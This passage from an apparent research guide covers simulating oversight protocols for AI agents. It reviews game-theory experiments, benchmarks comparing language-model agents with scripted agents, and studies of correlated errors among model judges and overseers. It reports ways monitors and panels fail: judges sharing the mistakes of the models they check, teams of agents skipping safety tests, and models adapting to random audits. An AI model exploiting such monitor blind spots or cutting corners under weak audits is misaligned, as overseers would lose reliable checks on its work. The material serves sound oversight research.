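*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) simulates players who follow this rule. If a fraction *c* of a moody player's neighbours cooperated in the last round, the player cooperates with probability *d* + *γc* after cooperating and *a* + *βc* after defecting. With one of the paper's sets of values (*d* = 0.345, *γ* = 0.64, *a* = 0.224, *β* = −0.072), a player who has just cooperated does so again 34.5% of the time if no neighbour cooperated and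 98.5% of the time if all of them did. A player who has just defected rarely switches to cooperating, however many neighbours cooperated.

This rule does not use payoffs. A cluster of cooperators may earn more than the defectors around it, but its earnings don't lead other agents to copy it. Cooperation settled at the same level on a lattice, a random network, and a network with a few highly connected hubs, and in a population with no fixed network.

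A short calculation gives that level. Let *ρ* be the share of each type of player and *P* its long-run probability of cooperating, with subscripts C for mostly cooperating, D for mostly defecting and X for moody. Then

*c* = *ρ*_C *P*_C + *ρ*_D *P*_D + *ρ*_X *P*_X, where *P*_X = (*a* + *βc*)/(1 + *a* − *d* + (*β* − *γ*)*c*).

In one of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' examples, 5.3% of the players cooperate two thirds of the time, 58.6% cooperate one third of the time, and the remaining 36.1% are moody players, who all cooperate at first. Cooperation starts at 59% and, according to the equations, ends at about 34%.

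The same group also ran the game with people, 625 of them on a lattice and 604 on a heterogeneous network, in which some players had many more neighbours than others. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both. These levels are close to the simulated ones, but this only weakly supports the rule, because the rule came from similar players in an earlier experiment. The similar results on two very different networks are better evidence, since the rule implies them and most payoff-based simulations do not.

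Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared seven behavioural rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They tried each rule on artificial networks and on two real ones: the email contacts of 1,133 people at a university and a network of 10,679 users of encryption software. Four of the rules compare payoffs, for example by copying the neighbour who earned the most. With these four rules, the final level of cooperation depended heavily on the network.

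It did not depend on the network under the other three:

- **The voter rule:** copy a neighbour at random.
- **Best response:** shift towards the move that would have earned more against what the neighbours just did.
- **Reinforcement learning:** repeat moves that paid better than expected and avoid those that paid worse.

The difference between the two kinds of rule can be a matter of degree. One of the payoff-based rules includes a setting for how often players mistakenly copy someone less successful. With enough mistakes, it behaves much like the voter rule.

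A rule can also predict the network's effect correctly but get the level of cooperation wrong. The voter rule and best response both correctly predict that the network makes no difference. But average cooperation stays at its starting level of 50% under the voter rule and eventually falls to zero under best response, while in people it was 35%.

The measured rule has limits too. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues point out that they can't use it to study other payoffs, because it doesn't relate people's behaviour to the size of the payoffs. Similarly, an overseer who measures how often agents cheat under one penalty can't use that measurement alone to predict how often they will cheat under another.

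The payoff-based simulations were still partly right. In biology, a higher payoff means more offspring, so successful strategies spread even if no animal compares itself with its neighbours. Something similar could happen with AI agents. If a developer keeps and copies the agents that score highest, their strategies spread through the population, whatever rule each agent follows within a single run.

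### A prediction that held

Simulated or theoretical agents can match how people behave. Suppose people guess the answer to a question one after another, each with some private evidence and a view of some earlier guesses. If the earlier people also copied, many of their guesses repeat the same few pieces of evidence. Models of naive inference assume that people still treat every guess as new evidence. They predict that people learn more from one another when each sees fewer of the others' guesses, because an early mistake is then less likely to mislead the whole group.

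Dasaratha and He tested this prediction in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019). They used groups of 40 people. Members saw each earlier guess with a probability of 25% in sparse groups and 75% in dense ones. Seeing other people's guesses improved accuracy twice as much in the sparse groups as in the dense ones.

A second version of the experiment tested this explanation. The first 32 people saw only their private evidence, and the last eight also saw some of those 32 guesses, so none of the guesses they saw was a copy of another. This time the denser network did better, with accuracy of 72.5% for people who saw each guess with a probability of 75%, compared with 68.2% for those who saw each with a probability of 25%.

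This prediction had an advantage over Lazer and Friedman's, because other experiments had already found that people neglect correlations, even in simple settings.

### Swapping the rules

These cases suggest a procedure for simulations of oversight protocols:

1. State the conclusion as a comparison, such as "secret voting is more accurate than open voting".
2. List every behavioural rule in the simulation, including how agents make their first move and what they do when they learn nothing new.
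3. For each rule, find a rival that real agents might plausibly follow.
4. Swap in one rival at a time, keep everything else the same, and see whether the conclusion holds, disappears or reverses.
5. In the target system, measure the behaviour covered by any rule whose swap reversed the conclusion.

The third step is easy to do badly, because a rival rule can be too similar to the original. Lazer and Friedman's result would probably have held if "copy the best neighbour" had been changed to "copy the best neighbour 90% of the time". Useful rival rules come from experiments, competing theories, and reading what real agents did in a small trial. A single trial run would have revealed the rule "start in the exact centre of the map", which no list of standard rules would have included.

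For an example, take a simulated panel of five judges. Each judge's first impression is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If they vote in secret, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, as in the five-round debate. If they vote openly, one after another, each follows any answer that is at least two votes ahead and otherwise votes according to the first impression. The first two judges agree on the right answer 49% of the time, and the rest then follow them. They disagree 42% of the time, which leaves the vote level and the process starts again with the next two. The open panel is therefore right with probability

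0.49 + 0.42 × 0.49 + 0.42² × 0.7 = 0.819.

The researcher concludes that votes should be secret. The rule to question is what judges do with what they learn from one another.

| What an open panel's judges do | Accuracy | Compared with secret voting (83.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a lead of two votes | 81.9% | Slightly worse |
| Follow any lead | 70.0% | Worse |
| Ignore the other votes | 83.7% | The same |
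| Accept the right answer if any judge has it | 99.8% | Much better |
| Accept the wrong answer if any judge has it | 16.8% | Much worse |

Changing how readily judges follow a lead changes the size of the difference but not its direction. The conclusion reverses when judges exchange reasons as well as votes, and a judge who spots the flaw in an argument can show it to the others. This contrast is close to Akçakır and colleagues' distinction between copying and collaborating.

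A real panel would probably behave differently on different questions. If a single judge with the right answer can convince the others on some questions, and on the rest the judges follow whichever answer leads by two votes, open voting becomes the better choice once the first kind makes up about 10% of the questions. But there may also be questions on which a single mistaken judge can convince the others, and each of those cancels the gain from between three and four questions of the first kind.

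The company therefore needs to know how often one judge's argument persuades a panel, both when that judge is right and when they are wrong. It can have real judges record their verdicts privately before and after the discussion. It should also measure how often first impressions are right, because the 10% threshold falls to about 4% if they are right 60% of the time and rises to about 21% if they are right 80% of the time.

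Swapping one rule at a time can miss effects that appear only when rules change together. For example, when all the agents start from the same point, changing how they copy each other may have little effect unless their starting points are varied too. When two rules might interact, the researcher should swap them together as well as separately.

Researchers often can't swap one behavioural rule for another in an experiment with people. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) notes that they can't ask their subjects to stop being influenced by confirmation bias, but they can remove the bias from a model. This makes simulation useful for finding out which behaviour to measure.

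A behavioural rule has to be tested on the quantity that the conclusion depends on. Wunder, Suri and Watts, in *Empirical agent based models of cooperation in public goods games*, fitted rules to the choices of more than 150 people who played almost a hundred games about contributing to a common fund. A rule with only three parameters predicted average contributions extremely well but predicted their variation around that average extremely poorly. That rule might be good enough for estimating the total in the fund, but it would be no use to an overseer whose protocol fails when a few agents contribute nothing.

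## Measuring whether language models behave as the scripted agents do

Once a researcher knows which behavioural rule a conclusion depends on, the next step is to test whether language models follow it in the same situation. Several studies from 2026 do this with games simple enough to compare scripts, people and models numerically. The models often behave differently from the scripts, and small changes to the prompt or the game's rules can change their behaviour.

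### Twelve models in five classic games

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, a benchmark that tests whether groups of language models behave like groups of people. It includes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a public-goods game, a set of bargaining games, a guessing game and the naming game, in which agents try to settle on a shared name. Twelve open-weight models played these games in 9,115 runs.

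In the public-goods game, each of four players receives 20 points a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pool, so contributing one point gives the group 1.6 points but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and about 15% by the tenth round.

Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests to compare the models with these figures. An ordinary significance test may miss a real difference if the sample is small or noisy. In an equivalence test, the model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human figure lies entirely within a set margin. For public goods, the margin was ten percentage points, which Bin Tareaf published before the first run.

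Of the eleven models with enough data, eight passed in the first round and none passed in the last. Seven were contributing more in the last round than in the first, and three were contributing the same. Qwen3-32B, the only one that declined, went from 15% to nothing, so it didn't match people in either round.

Simple scripts matched human behavior better than most of the language models did. A scripted conditional cooperator, which bases its contribution on what the others give, lowered its contribution from 48% to 7%, reproducing a human decline that ten of the eleven models did not show. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a scripted learner cooperated 42% of the time, within the 20% to 50% range found in human studies. All twelve language models were outside that range, with ten cooperating at least 73% of the time and two almost never cooperating.

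Some models also responded to punishment in the opposite way from people. In a second version of the public-goods game, players could give up one point to take three away from someone else. This option raises contributions among people, though the human result used for comparison comes from a single experiment. In four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, the option lowered final-round contributions, by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. A researcher simulating fines would probably script agents to behave better when fines are possible, which would be the wrong direction for these four models.

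### Changing the form and changing the payoffs

Bin Tareaf also varied the set-up one feature at a time. Presenting the same information in a different form, for example by laying out an agent's description as a table, made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, for example by giving the agents selfish personalities or asking them to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111.

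Sensitivity to form is rarer but harder to justify. Listing the two actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85% to about 27%. The lower rate is within the human range, so a researcher who used that order might have concluded that the model plays like a person. In the naming game, Phi-3 never settled on a name with the table layout, though it otherwise did in 90% of runs.

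To check whether the models were merely recalling published results, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour was no longer rewarded. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing if the responder rejects, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40.

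Only one of the twelve models had its threshold there, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which puts its threshold roughly where people's is in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10.

### Three grades of claim

SILICA sorts claims about these simulated groups into three tiers:

1. An **exploratory** claim holds in the standard set-up for at least one model.
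2. A **robust** claim also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the varied set-ups, in at least three model families, and the altered payoffs don't reverse it.
3. A **transferable** claim also passes the equivalence test against human data, and the transcripts are consistent with the mechanism behind the human result.

No finding reached the third tier. Only one reached the second, which was that groups of models settle on a shared name.

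The models in Bin Tareaf's test agreed on a name quickly partly because all the agents saw the names in the same order. Six models agreed after 50 exchanges, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. In the five with full records, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first 20 exchanges. When each agent got its own random order, these five models still settled on a name, but took 75 to 129 exchanges. Bin Tareaf had at first mistakenly concluded that the models were retrieving a convention from memory and not negotiating one.

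SILICA's main limitation is that its models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may behave differently. Also, the analysis plan that Bin Tareaf published before the first run included the equivalence margins but not the tiers. Under a different definition of "robust", more findings might have qualified, or none.

### Choosing what to compare the script with

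Simulated agents need to match people only when they stand in for people, such as human judges. This implies, though Bin Tareaf does not argue it, that researchers should compare a script for debaters or other overseen agents with the model they plan to deploy, using the prompts and tools it will have. In the public-goods game, the conditional cooperator substitutes well for people but poorly for ten of the eleven models.

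The margin should depend on the conclusion. To claim that real three-round debates come within two points of the simulated 78.4%, a researcher has to show that *p*, the judge's chance of getting a round right, is within about 1.6 points of 0.7. This takes more than 2,200 single-round judgements, even if exactly 70% of them are correct. To claim only that three rounds are better than one, the researcher has to show that *p* is above one half, and 21 correct judgements out of 30 would be fairly good evidence of that. Both claims also depend on the rounds being independent, which requires a separate test.

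### Rule-following agents and model populations

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) compared scripted agents directly with seven language models. In each game, three agents with different amounts of resources must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule decides which agent to eliminate. Elimination stands in for something like shutting down or throttling an agent. Chen tried five rules on 228 combinations of resources and targets, in 33,924 games.

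The scripted reference agents play the equilibrium in which the most agents survive, except that they contribute a random amount 10% of the time. Chen defines the Institutional Alignment Gap as the share of agents eliminated in a language-model population minus the share eliminated in the reference. The table gives the share eliminated for the reference and for four of the seven models.

| Who is eliminated if the group falls short | Scripted reference | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 nano |
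|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round, then everyone | 47% | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| A random agent | 79% | 16% | 40% | 21% | 9% |
| An agent chosen by vote | 25% | 18% | 76% | 47% | 8% |
| The poorest agent | 4% | 48% | 71% | 46% | 15% |
| The richest agent | 26% | 9% | 37% | 58% | 22% |

Someone who chose a rule by simulating the reference agents would choose to eliminate the poorest agent, because that rule loses only 4% of them. The gap for this rule ranged from 11 to 67 points across the seven populations, and the rule was not the safest on average for any of them. Six populations did best when nobody was eliminated until the last round, which was the second-worst rule for the reference agents. The seventh, Gemini 3 Pro, did best when the richest agent was at risk.

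Chen presents the reference as a standard of safe play and not as a prediction, so these gaps don't refute it. They do show how badly it would work as a substitute for the models. (Chen says that the reference has losses because of its random contributions, but also that every gap keeps its sign without them. Both can't be true of the negative gaps, since no population can lose fewer agents than a reference that loses none. The positive gaps don't have this problem.)

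Within each population, changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.1, Chen removed the sentence saying that the poorest agent would be eliminated. The share of one-round games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%. Chen attributes this drop to no longer naming a target, since the payoffs were the same. But the change also removed information, because the richer agents no longer knew they were safe. Less dramatic wording that kept all the information lowered the share only from 87% to 84% in three-round games. The agents therefore seem more sensitive to content than to form, and a script could include this effect by specifying what each agent knows. Hiding the target had less effect in three-round games, where the share was 65%, because agents inferred the rule from the first elimination.

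The rules of interaction also mattered in a market. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models trade as four buyers and four sellers under five sets of rules, keeping the traders' values and costs the same each time. The models achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade in a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and a central rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. They achieved 56.4% when the rules paired buyers and sellers at random and let each side make one offer.

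Chupilkin had no scripted traders, but we can calculate how perfectly honest ones would do. If buyers always bid what the item is worth to them and sellers always ask exactly their cost, they would achieve 100% of the gains in the call market and an average of 84.4% in random pairs. Honest traders would therefore also do worse in random pairs, but they would lose 16 points, while the models lost 32. The extra loss came from models that held out for a better price and missed a worthwhile trade.

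The call market did better than random pairing for all four models tested, but it was not the best format for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8% in the call market but 81.4% in a continuous double auction, in which traders arrive one at a time and can accept an existing offer or post their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% in the call market and only 35.2% in the auction. Testing either model under only one set of rules would give a misleading idea of how well it trades.

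### Responsibility that nobody takes

A script can also leave out a behaviour. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders.

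With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and between one and five points for two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would deal with a problem when working alone fail to do so in a group. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than the single agent. Across the five models, single agents and teams differed by an average of 24 points, which shrank to 4 once the analysis controlled for these behaviours. The experimenters observed the behaviours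 but did not assign them, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference.

A simple script might have every agent test the finished program with probability 20%, whatever the others do. A single agent then tests it 20% of the time, but at least one member of a team of nine does so 87% of the time, so the simulated team is much safer. The team would test less often than the single agent only if each member's probability fell below 2.5%. A researcher could easily write that into the script, but would have little reason to do so before seeing real teams.

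The script could also lead to bad advice about how to organise the team. Peer review did not reliably help, though it should if every extra check is another chance to catch a mistake. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Teams again did worse, but the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, and that share was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A measurement of diffusion on one task therefore may not apply to another, even for the same model.

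### What to measure

These results suggest testing how the real models respond to changes in five things: incentives, wording, history, role and model family.

A test of incentives should include a case in which the behaviour brings no benefit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents contributed to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund missed its target, the agents would lose their remaining savings with some probability. Reaching the target was worthwhile for the group as a whole only if that probability was above one half. Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Three mostly gave the right answer when asked which strategy earned more, but their contributions hardly changed. Tests therefore need to observe what models do,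 because their answers about what they should do may not predict it. For an audit protocol, the equivalent test would measure how often agents cut corners when audits never happen, when they always happen, and at several rates in between.

The size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it also need separate tests. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes models trained under random audits that differed in probability but had the same expected penalty. For every tenfold increase in the probability of an audit, a judge's preference rate for the trained model's answers over the starting model's rose by 3.9 points. A script that responds only to expected value would behave the same way under all of these audits.

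The most informative changes to **wording**, such as reversing the order of the options, keep the information the same. Testing only one rewording is not enough, because a model can respond much more to one than to another. In Huynh and colleagues' standard game, Grok 4.20 contributed an average of 35 units. Its average fell to 32 under one rewording and 21 under another, while the other four models' contributions barely changed.

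Scripted partners are useful for testing how a model responds to past interactions, because the researcher controls what the model sees. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses partners that always make the same move, partners that copy the model's last move, and partners that punish a selfish move for one round and then forgive it. An overseer could similarly use an auditor that never checks, one that always checks, and one that checks more often after finding a problem. In the repeated games of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), language models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, whereas many scripts assume that agents respond mainly to what others did.

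Similar final outcomes can hide such differences. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat the large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. They tested nine models and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to the human data. As with people, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the type of network made little difference. But on the lattice, the agents' chance of cooperating again after a cooperative move typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. The agents also varied much less from one another than people did.

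Role matters most for a model playing a human judge. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested ten models on 45 findings from 12 human studies. When people showed an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Telling the models to act as human participants brought them closer to the human result on 15 findings and took them further away on another 15. The behavior of a model told "you are a busy annotator" therefore needs to be checked against that of real annotators who are busy.

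Finally, all of these tests should use the **model family** and version that the overseer will deploy. In SILICA, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of similar size from the same company, cooperated in all of them. If the deployment will combine different models, the tests should too. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the Gemini agents had not contributed extra to cover the shortfall.

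## Testing whether the agents' errors are independent

A simulated panel can perform very differently from a real one even if each simulated judge is as accurate as the real judge it stands for. The panel's accuracy also depends on whether the judges make mistakes on the same questions, and testing one judge at a time can't show that.

### Why simulated panels improve with size

Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem explains why simulated panels usually get better as they grow. It covers an odd number of judges choosing between two answers. If they vote independently and each is right with the same probability *p*, above one half, a larger panel is more likely to have a correct majority, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. The theorem describes both the simulated three-round debate and the five judges voting in secret.

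Judges' errors are independent when one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another judge more likely to get it wrong. A scripted panel has this property unless the researcher removes it, because the program draws a new random number for each judge. Real judges have often learned from the same material, and some questions mislead most of them.

The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation *ρ* between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With *N* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, the share of judges who are right has variance

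*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*.

For *n* independent judges the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would produce the same variance:

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

This number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation of only 0.1, a panel of a thousand judges is equivalent to about ten independent ones.

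### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective number for nine language models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

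The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Their individual error rates were between 28% and 36%, so if their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair (about 0.04, the product of the rates times 1,000). On 29 of the 51 pairs, all nine chose the same wrong label, so 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

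The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the actual and simulated majorities. Cleverer ways of weighting the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any of four datasets. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

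Some of the human labels are debatable, so a few of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable answers. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

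### From 98% to 84%

Suppose nine judges are each right 80% of the time. If they are independent, we can add up the probabilities that nine, eight, seven, six or five of them are right:

0.134 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.176 + 0.066 = 0.980.

One way to add correlation is to let some questions be harder than others. In a beta-binomial model, each question has its own probability *q*, drawn from a beta distribution, and every judge gets that question right with probability *q*. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, uses the distribution Beta(*pk*, (1 − *p*)*k*), where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1. With *p* = 0.8 and Kohli's correlation of 0.391, *k* is 1.558 and the distribution is Beta(1.246, 0.312). The probability that exactly *x* of the nine judges are right is then

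C(9, *x*) B(*x* + 1.246, 9 − *x* + 0.312)/B(1.246, 0.312),

where C(9, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* judges out of nine and B is the beta function. Adding the same five cases gives

0.4799 + 0.1455 + 0.0926 + 0.0689 + 0.0548 = 0.842.

The panel now improves on a single judge by four points instead of 18. All nine judges are wrong on 1.9% of questions, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on about one in two million.

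The exact loss depends on what makes the judges err together. The judges are right 80% of the time in every row of this table, and the correlation is 0.391 in all but the first.

| Why the judges err together | Nine judges | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| They don't (independent errors) | 98.0% | 100% |
| On 39.1% of questions, everyone copies one judge | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Difficulty varies as in the beta-binomial model | 84.2% | 85.3% |
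| On 39% of questions each judge is right 48.7% of the time; the rest are easy | 79.3% | 61.0% |

In the last row, the panel is worse than a single judge, and adding judges makes it worse still. *Odds Law* explains when this kind of ceiling appears. If judges are more likely right than wrong on every question, correlation only slows the panel's progress towards certainty. But if there are questions that most judges get wrong, adding judges won't correct the panel's answers to them.

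The beta-binomial model is a reasonable starting point for language models. Liu's version, which also tracks whether wrong answers coincide, predicted panel accuracy on seven benchmarks with an average error of 2.8 points. However, it overestimated accuracy by ten points on one set of 30 hard maths problems.

### Overseers that share the mistakes of the systems they check

The same problem arises with a single overseer. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that two models accept a false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept it as

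*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, both accept 4.2%. So a scripted overseer with independent errors would miss 10% of the other model's mistakes, while a real overseer with correlated errors would miss 42%.

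Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether overseers favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracies would predict, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. Nine models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

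One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This can happen when a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have made the same mistake, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

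Both papers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average when choosing the better of two responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. A simulation calibrated on small models may therefore assume too much independence for the models an overseer will use.

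### When one average correlation is not enough

The correlation between agents' errors can differ depending on whether the work they are judging is good or bad. Li and Hai (2026) allowed for this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, where they analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review.

The distinction matters most for strict voting rules. Suppose each of five judges approves bad work 25% of the time, and the protocol requires unanimous approval. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of bad work gets through. If their errors on bad work have a correlation of 0.391, 5.4% gets through under the beta-binomial model. Correlation between their errors on good work does not affect this figure.

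Li and Hai fitted their model to half of the items and used it to predict the losses from wrong decisions on the other half. It explained 96.7% of the variation in losses, compared with 84.0% for a model that assumed independence. Majority voting gave a loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the number of approvals according to how harmful each kind of mistake is cut the loss to 52.5, even assuming independence. Accounting for correlation had a smaller practical benefit, cutting the loss only slightly further, to 50.8.

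Hossain and colleagues show that a panel can also look more independent while becoming less reliable. They reversed the correct answers on some comparisons to imitate a shared failure in which a group of judges all tend to favour a response because of its position. Reversing the answers on 20% of the comparisons lowered the correlation between votes from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the effective number from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the verdicts backed by at least three quarters of the judges were correct. Because the failure was artificial, the result doesn't show how often such groups occur.

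### What diversity and reading the reasoning can recover

One response to correlated errors is to build panels from different models, which works better than asking one model repeatedly. In Liu's experiments, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Four different models scored 70.0% on a set of only 30 competition maths problems, while 32 samples from one model scored 43.3%. Panels of different models also scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher when Liu matched the panels' size and average accuracy.

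Maths problems suit this approach because they have many possible wrong answers, so mistaken models rarely agree. The models in Liu's panel never all gave the same wrong answer on those 30 problems, but they did on 14.3% of questions in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When judges can only approve or reject, any who are wrong about the same case must agree with each other.

Choosing models from different families is a crude way to get diversity. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activations, that share rose slightly. Under the formula, replacing a model that accepts 10% of false claims with one that accepts 15% is enough to cancel the benefit of mixing families. When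 Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93.

Mixing strong and weak models has a similar trade-off. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier models, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models from different companies scored 93.3% on their own.

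Comparing how the models write may be a better way to choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much more a program could compress two models' responses together than separately. Panels of five models chosen to be diverse on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. The measure requires only responses to ordinary prompts, with no answer key.

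Another approach is to examine the agents' reasoning instead of counting their votes. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the panel often had the correct answer and outvoted it. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the points where the agents' reasoning diverges and have another model decide which branch has better support. This method was about 3.2 points more accurate on average than majority voting.

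When the majority was wrong but another agent was right, the method recovered the correct answer 65% of the time on school maths problems and 82% of the time on competition problems. It also overturned correct majorities, 3% of them on school maths and 8% on competition problems. With the strongest model tested, the gain on school maths was only 0.4 to 0.7 points. If every agent makes the same mistake, as on some of Kohli's 51 pairs, the method has no correct branch to find.

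### Measuring the errors before trusting the panel

An overseer should give the real judges a sample of work with known answers, using the prompts and kinds of task they will face in deployment. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items. Testing more accurate judges takes a larger sample, since a judge that is wrong 8% of the time makes only about 16 mistakes in 200 items. Even with 400 comparisons, Hossain and colleagues' interval for the correlation among three frontier models ran from 0.42 to 0.68.

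The overseer should calculate correlations separately for good and bad work, and count how many items fooled no judges, one judge, two judges and so on. These counts can reveal a group of misleading items that the average correlation hides. Even if no item in a sample of 200 fooled every judge, such items could still make up to 1.5% of the work, at 95% confidence.

The simulation can then pick an item from the sample at random and use all the judges' recorded votes on it, instead of drawing each judge's error separately. This preserves the way their errors coincide without the researcher having to choose a formula for it. The researcher can check whether nine judges still beat three, and whether either panel beats the best single judge, then confirm the results on items kept out of the simulation. The method does not work for judges who discuss the case before voting, because the discussion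 would change their votes.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for when the correct answers are unknown. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake, so the rate at which this happens is a lower bound on their rate of shared errors. A low rate is not evidence of independence, though, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

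## Debate: from idealised players to human and model judges

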